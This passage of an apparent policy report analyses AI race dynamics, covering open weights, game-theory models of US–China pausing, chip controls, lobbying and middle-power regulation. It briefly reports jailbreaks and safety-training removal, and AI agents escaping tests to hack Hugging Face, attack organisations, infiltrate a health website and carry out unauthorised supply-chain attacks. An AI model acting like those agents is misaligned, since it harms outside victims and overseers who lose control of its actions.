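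These reasons get weaker as a developer catches up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company half a year behind the frontier could earn $50 million from a closed model. If it publishes the weights, competitors can host the model too and its own sales fall to $30 million, but it gains publicity worth $40 million, so it comes out $20 million ahead. Once its model is among the best, it might earn $400 million from a closed version, or $150 million plus the same publicity from an open one, so publishing the weights would leave it $210 million worse off. This would explain why Alibaba and Meta both closed their strongest models as they improved, although neither has explained it in these terms.

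Mistral makes money from openness in another way, by charging customers for support and custom work. Many of these customers are European businesses and public bodies that want to run AI on their own machines without sending data to an American company. Mistral has sometimes withheld a model's weights, as it did with the first Mistral Large in 2024.

Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models because running them requires chips, which Nvidia sells. It has no valuable subscription service that a free model could undercut, so it probably has less reason than any other developer to keep weights private for profit.

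Competition can also push developers toward openness. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel notes that OpenAI admitted it released its open-weight gpt-oss models partly because of Chinese open-weight models.

### Safeguards that nobody can recall

A developer that runs its model as an online service can correct a mistake by banning an abusive customer, tightening a filter or withdrawing the model. It loses those options once the weights are public. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model kept circulating.

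Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem of misuse, because users can remove the refusals with further training. In October 2023, a team at Palisade Research reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Mistral didn't try to prevent misuse of its first model, which it released in September 2023 with a note that the model had no moderation mechanism.

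Openness therefore changes which safety work is worth doing. Filters and refusals still protect ordinary users from accidents, but they barely slow a determined criminal. A safeguard that keeps the model from ever learning a dangerous skill is much harder to undo. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, have recently released models with weaker offensive hacking skills, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). This approach has a bigger drawback, however, since a model that is worse at breaking into software may also be worse at fixing it.

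The same freedom also helps defenders. Lawfare quotes a company that used a self-hosted open-weight model during a cyberattack to do in hours what would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. But attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Clark relays a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short time before today's best hacking abilities become available without the safeguards that closed developers apply.

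Outside scrutiny partly makes up for this. Anyone can examine published weights, and a developer can't quietly fix the version that critics are testing. Scrutiny also grows as the models improve. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking skills. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot later began a review after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

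Scrutiny is most useful before a model's weights are released. Concordia published its findings about V4 Pro on November 25, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model. The findings could influence DeepSeek's next model, and perhaps helped prompt its new policy, but DeepSeek couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

### If every developer shared everything

Gan finds that complete openness would make pacing easier, even though open weights should make it harder. In his ideal version, every developer publishes all its findings about capabilities at once, so they all work from the same frontier.

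That removes competition for the prize, because no developer can get ahead. With three developers, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, however hard it works.

A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. When developers work separately, one that waits a month bears the full loss from its delay but removes only its own third of the hazard, which triples its hurdle for waiting from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. With a shared frontier, a developer that cuts its research by the same amount delays everyone, itself included, by only a third of a month. It then bears a third of the loss and removes a third of the hazard, so its hurdle drops to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

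Developers in Gan's example therefore slow to the 69-month pace of the common rule even without the rule. The industry in this example is safer because companies do less research when rivals can copy the results for free, an effect economists usually complain about.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

1. **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. For Kimi K3's weights the planned delay was only 11 days after launch, but developers may work on a model for months before launching it.
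2. **Private research.** Any finding that a developer keeps to itself gives it a reason to race again. Chinese developers that publish weights generally keep their training data and training code private, as ChinaTalk notes.
3. **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach competitors abroad, which Gan's model leaves out.

The last two together describe the present situation fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can study whatever DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, but they don't publish their own best models. This one-way sharing helps followers learn from one another but doesn't stop the leaders from pulling ahead. The leaders would also give up the most by sharing too, since they have the best chance of winning and full openness would leave the winner to chance.

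In Gan's analysis, catastrophe means losing control of AI during its development. The calculation leaves out people who download a model to attack a hospital or grow a virus, and full openness would help them as much as it helped the developers.

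## What would make the United States or China slow down?

The US and Chinese governments can both stop an AI product. New Chinese rules made Alibaba and ByteDance take their agents offline in the summer of 2026, and in June an American export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight. Neither government has used such powers to slow AI development in general. What might persuade them to do so depends on what each wants from AI and what it thinks it would lose if the other got ahead.

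### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, and having the government, especially the military, buy more of it.

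American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race means. Many in the Biden administration feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Some of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A government that sees AI mainly as an export has less reason to fear a Chinese AGI, but also less reason to fear losing control of an American one.

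Trump's position shifted somewhat in the autumn of 2026. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the US would keep its lead (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A day later, he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026).

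On September 29, five leading developers and Nvidia signed a short White House accord on safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

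Trump came to accept some safety investment, as long as the US stayed ahead, but he did not accept pacing AI development. Voter opposition doesn't seem to be the reason. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

### What American states require

The main binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states, because the White House prefers self-regulation. The trade site The Paypers describes the laws in California and New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law.

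| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

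These laws mostly require what careful developers already did voluntarily. They should raise safety investment at the less careful companies, but none limits how fast a company may develop stronger models. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a state that tried to slow its developers would probably have to fight the federal government too.

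### What Beijing wants

China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's main current plan, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to get people and businesses to use AI. Its targets for AI agents and smart devices are 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

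Beijing also wants to stop depending on foreign chips. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have reason to push harder for a fully self-reliant supply chain, and that the word "race" oversimplifies what the two countries want.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Transformer offers some evidence for this, noting that a state-run AGI project would need a huge amount of computing power in one place and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool China's chips. Chinese spending also suggests that the country is not racing. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba's three-year investment plan is less than a tenth of the $650 billion that the four biggest American cloud and internet groups planned to spend in 2026 alone.

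This evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy the chips, several openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. But if the official plans reflect Beijing's aims, it would give up little by renouncing superintelligence. It would lose much more by accepting limits on ordinary AI, which it is counting on for economic growth.

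### How Beijing answered the call for pacing

Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Beijing responded mainly to the second part. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Beijing didn't offer to slow down, but it didn't reject a slowdown as such, since Guo also said that all parties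 should work together.

Chinese officials do worry about AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. But his main worry was that hostile forces would use AI against China's political system and infrastructure. Fear of a rival's AI is a reason to race, unlike fear of losing control of AI, which is a reason to stop.

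### When would a state pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put both fears into one model. Two states are competing to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to pause or race. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is how far the leader is ahead, starting from 0 at parity.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0, where a state doesn't mind losing to a careful rival, to 1, where losing is worth nothing.
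- **The cost of uncontrolled AI, C,** is how bad a catastrophe would be for each state. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** determines how much luck affects who wins.

A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

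P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two start with equal capability and σ = 0.1, this raises the state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

Suppose W = 1, so the loser gets nothing. At parity, if both states pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time, and that win is worth an average of 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore better if C is below about 1.6.

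If the rival is racing anyway, a state that also races can expect 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses can expect about 0.18 − 0.12C, because it will probably lose but makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. Pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9.

Each state thus has two thresholds, one for pausing if its rival pauses and one for pausing even if its rival races. With q as a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s = 0.85 as the chance that a racing winner stays in control, and B = (1 − s)/σ, the two thresholds are:

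- pause if the rival pauses: C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- pause even if the rival races: C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these come to about 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. The laggard has a higher q than the leader, so a catastrophe has to look worse before the laggard will pause.

| A state pauses if C is above | At parity | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
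|---|---|---|---|
| when its rival pauses | 1.6 | −0.4 (so always) | 3.6 |
| when its rival races | 8.9 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

The thresholds produce four possible outcomes:

- **Both race.** At parity, this happens when C is below 1.6.
- **The states have a trust problem.** At parity, with C between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.
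- **Both pause.** At parity, this requires a C above 8.9.
- **Only the leader pauses.** With a gap of 0.2, this happens when C is between 1.35 and 3.6.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). If both sides race or both pause, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. When the laggard races, pausing cuts the leader's chance to 62 percent but raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.51, so the leader prefers to pause. The laggard then prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. With the leader pausing, a catastrophe can happen only if the laggard wins, and 15 percent of those wins end in one, so the overall chance is about 6 percent.

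A smaller prize makes pausing easier. At parity, lowering the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Making the result more random helps even more, because a state then gains less from racing. Raising the randomness, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

### How far to trust the thresholds

A state that "pauses" in this model keeps competing with complete safety rather than stopping development, and it may still win. The leader gives up little by pausing because it will probably win anyway. Suppose instead that both states agree to stop completely, that each then gets half the value of a win, and that a state that breaks the agreement wins for certain. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than the 0.5 from keeping it unless C is above 2.3. At C = 2, a leader that would match a pause in the original model would break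 this agreement.

Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same C, although governments disagree about the danger. If the US put C at 5 and China put it at 1, and the two were level in the race, China would race whatever the US did, and the US would race in response. Convincing only Washington of the danger would achieve little unless Washington put C above 8.9. If Beijing were convinced as well, each state would at least be willing to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same.

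Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure by judgment, after surveys in which at least 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 10 percent or more. If the risk from racing were 5 percent, the thresholds at parity would be about 2.9 and 5.2. The second threshold falls because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so lowering the danger also lowers the speed gained. The paper intends σ to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't fully do so because somebody always wins in the model.

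What governments believe also matters. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and they point to open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international network of safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, argues that American officials now talk as if W were at its maximum, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

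States aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has an election to win, which can favour short-term results. With only one round, neither state can respond to what the other does.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a simpler model to compare what a country gains and loses by racing. Two equal countries each choose between steady and accelerated development. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half.

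Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, they have a trust problem, in which each will hold back if it trusts the other to. For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and x is 0.2, accelerating alone gains a country 3. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2 and have a trust problem if c is 5.

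In the RAND model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, however large the harm c, because the rival's acceleration causes that harm anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back can benefit a country because its AI will be safe if it wins the race. The RAND assumption seems better if any reckless project could cause a disaster, while Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems better if the first superintelligence determines the outcome.

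The RAND researchers also consider countries that choose again each round until someone reaches AGI, earning money from AI along the way. Suppose accelerating in a given round brings a country a net gain of 1 unit if AGI arrives in that round and a net loss of 0.1 if it doesn't. Steady development is then stable only while the chance of AGI arriving is below about 9 percent a round. An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seems distant and collapse as it gets close. In practice, accelerating may well bring in more money straight away, which would make even an early agreement fragile.

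Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the trust problem is the right description. They start from what advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a race has three dangers:

1. The side that is losing has a reason to attack the other's data centres or chip factories before it is too late.
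2. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the country that built it.
3. Whoever controlled the AI could seize power at home, so an American victory might end American democracy.

A country that fears losing control of superintelligence may still race to build it. For example, the US might think that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the US doesn't. If the US considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it would build its own. An agreement that cut China's chance to below 10 percent would reverse that decision.

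In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The text implies that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone, although the printed table swaps these two payoffs. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they say that verification needn't be perfect. But if holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

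Their argument is most persuasive to a government that believes in superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who holds this view has no reason to fear the three dangers, but may still want to stay ahead of China commercially. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would soon start a war over data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

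Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which inspectors could distinguish from ordinary ones. Sinha replies that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Inspectors would probably need to see what the chips are doing. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, assumes audits that catch cheating 80 percent of the time and finds that cooperation can last if punishment is credible and sharing knowledge brings enough benefit. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, finds that dangers that build up over time could also lead states to cooperate.

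### What chip controls do to the race

The US has tried harder to slow China than to slow itself. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern about anyone misusing advanced AI had turned into concern that China would reach AGI first.

Trump has both loosened and tightened the chip controls. In October 2025, Phenomenal World (2025) described his administration's new priority as exporting the full range of American chips, data storage and models. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. His administration later tightened the rules on renting Nvidia's chips to Chinese firms. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith warns that large numbers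 of advanced chips may have reached China anyway, through smuggling and loopholes.

Supporters of the controls, such as Amodei, say that a bigger lead would give the US more room to slow down. Roussel and colleagues' formulas partly agree. Take W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2 again:

| Capability gap | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 0% or 15% |
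| 0.2 | Only the leader pauses | 6% |
| 0.5 | Only the leader pauses | 0.4% |

A bigger lead makes the leader willing to pause alone, but it also removes the laggard's reason to pause too. Sinha concludes that only greater fear of catastrophe, not a shortage of chips, will stop the laggard from racing. The formulas support this, since at C = 2 a laggard that is well behind races no matter how large the gap is. But its chance of winning shrinks as the gap grows, so its racing matters less. If the US could get far enough ahead, it wouldn't need China's agreement. The paper doesn't convert its gap into months, so nobody can say whether a lead of six or seven months would be enough.

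The controls have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Phenomenal World argues that they were at least as likely to encourage Chinese innovation as to contain it. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, the US loses both its lead and something to bargain with. Before the spring 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Zhang (2026) expected chips and AI models to be among the most important subjects they would bargain over. The US could offer China chips in return for limits on AI, but every chip it sold would shrink the lead that makes it feel safe enough to pause.

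Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since the controls limit its sales. Sacks argued from inside the White House that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. If they are right, selling chips would keep China dependent and preserve American leverage. But it would also speed up Chinese AI in the meantime, which could make Washington even less willing to slow down.

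### Who is pushing whom?

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, describes technology companies as power brokers in the race between the US and China. The Transformer article, by one of the four, gives many examples. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

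Companies have used the rivalry between the United States and China to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic cites it to support chip controls, while Nvidia cites it to oppose them. Andreessen Horowitz used it to argue against safety tests. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

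The companies clearly wanted these policies, but it is harder to show that the companies caused them. Biden's officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and some executives surely believe what they say. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. Coefficient Giving was then called Open Philanthropy.

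Lobbying may work better for stopping a rule than for creating one. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for AI with three phone calls to Trump in August 2026. They reportedly argued that the body would entrench the three leading developers. This account comes from an opinion column, but it fits the companies' interests, since Meta and SpaceX were behind the leaders and Nvidia sells chips to everybody.

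American talk of a race also affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If this effect is common, companies that talk up the race in Washington also make it harder to persuade Beijing to slow down.

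Governments also put pressure on companies. After Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk, a label usually applied to foreign suppliers. Sinha takes this as evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured its regulator, since a captured regulator wouldn't punish it.

The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast Anthropic developed it, so it doesn't show how the US government would treat a company that slowed down alone. But if the government thinks the military depends on having the best models, it may see a unilateral pause as another refusal to cooperate. A developer that wanted to pause would then have to worry about the government's reaction as well as competition from its rivals.

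## What do governments behind the leaders want?

Most countries will have to live with advanced AI that someone else builds. The United States and China host about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while the rest of the world released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Most of the profit and military advantage from an AI built in California goes to the US, but if that AI escapes its developer's control, people in Kenya are in danger too.

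A country in that position would benefit from a slower race, but it also wants to use the leaders' models, and it can lose access to them overnight. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, points out that Washington's June order against Anthropic cut off all foreign users less than two weeks after the company had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model.

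Fear of losing access to the best AI models can keep a country from objecting to a faster race. Suppose a faster race is worth 10 to the US and 2 to a small ally, and the added risk of catastrophe harms each by 4 (the numbers are invented). The US gains 6 overall and the ally loses 2. But if the US punished the ally for objecting by withholding its best models, and this harmed the ally by 5, the ally would do better to say nothing. Objecting alongside 30 other countries would be safer, because cutting them all off would cost American companies a lot of foreign revenue.

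Governments have tried four main strategies. The effects in the table are judgments based on incentives, since nobody has measured them.

| Strategy | Example | Effect on the leaders' safety investment | Effect on their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate access to a market | European Union | Raises it, mainly for harms that reach Europe | Small |
| Evaluate models | United Kingdom | Raises it somewhat, while developers cooperate | Hardly any |
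| Finance and host computing power | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Speeds them up |
| Build national models | South Korea | Little | Little, unless a new model reaches the frontier |

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells to the EU's population of about 450 million, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

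These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now:

- demand documents, and access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw it
- fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

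The maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matched that of the first, its maximum fine would be about $980 million, nearly a thousand times New York's limit for a first violation. A developer that expected to lose more than 11 days' revenue by waiting might still risk the fine, though it would usually lose more from being shut out of the European market than from the fine.

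Even that wouldn't stop a company from developing its models or selling them elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions about privacy.

The first big test of the new powers may come soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. The Commission wants to know how many such incidents there were, whether they hit European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI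 et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). Officially, it has only asked the companies for information, and it received their answers on November 24.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

The models involved in these incidents were being tested, and it is unclear whether the Act's rules apply at that stage. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use.

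Some lawyers conclude that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the broader argument that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

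The official's reading gives developers a good reason to build secure test environments, because an escape would bring their research under the Act, but it gives them no reason to slow down. A company could spend months using a powerful unreleased model to build its successor, and the Commission would have no say as long as nothing escaped. Under the broader reading, the Commission could at least ask whether the company had assessed the risks.

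Enforcement is also politically risky. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could start a trade dispute that has little to do with AI safety.

Australia plans to copy the basic approach. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, the government announced on November 10 that it would make independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting compulsory for frontier developers operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't given a start date or said which companies the rules will cover. Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked the rules could more easily leave.

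### Britain's testers

Britain could regulate one of the leaders directly, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but the government has mostly chosen to test models instead. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and developers voluntarily give the institute access to models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's researchers have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

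The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably raises safety investment by giving developers expert testing they would otherwise have to arrange themselves, and by publishing findings that can embarrass careless developers. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

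But AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill and has some reason to be gentle, though the report on GPT-6 Astra was unfavourable to OpenAI. Companies can also limit what the public learns from outside testers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

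Testing can be dangerous too. During 122 test runs over four days in July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no real-world harm from them.

Byrne's committee wants Britain's AI safeguards to have legal force. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in those safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or to stop dangerous development. The committee proposes a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and block releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. That would let Britain enforce limits on the pace of AI development, at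 least for work done in the country.

Burnham has not gone that far. On November 30 he published a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. These principles would require more safety work, but none directly limits how fast a developer can go.

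### Gulf money and electricity

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia use their cheap energy and wealth to become partners of the leading developers. In May 2025, the UAE and the US announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to run. In November, Saudi Arabia's Humain agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

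This money helps developers keep up in the race. In a leaked message to staff in July 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Middle Eastern capital. He disliked the idea of enriching dictators but thought it would be difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

Gulf investors also back several competitors at once. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions, but funding all the rivals speeds them up without widening any developer's lead.

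A host could make safety testing a condition of cheap electricity, but a developer that objected could build elsewhere. The hosts also depend on Washington for chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states are therefore better placed to secure access for themselves than to tell American companies how to behave.

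### Do national models add racers?

South Korea has one of the more ambitious national programmes. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build large models from scratch, with government help to get chips and data. It wanted their models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, and planned to eliminate weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including one led by the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen.

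That decision suggests the programme is mainly about independence. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra firms make the race more dangerous, but each has a real chance of winning. A team that hopes to get within 5 percent of the leaders gives the leaders little reason to hurry.

The European Council on Foreign Relations wants the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others to pool the cost of frontier AI development in a joint programme, because catching up is probably too expensive for any of them alone. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers. An AI project as successful as Airbus would be a serious new competitor and so add to the pressure on everyone else.

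National models may do more harm to safety by making governments reluctant to regulate. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had a startup of its own, Aleph Alpha.

Canada shows that a government can fund a developer and still ask for oversight. It is investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian company Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* That is less than Alphabet spends on equipment in three days. Canada has also signed two international statements on AI safety, but neither is binding.

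### Could they press the leaders together?

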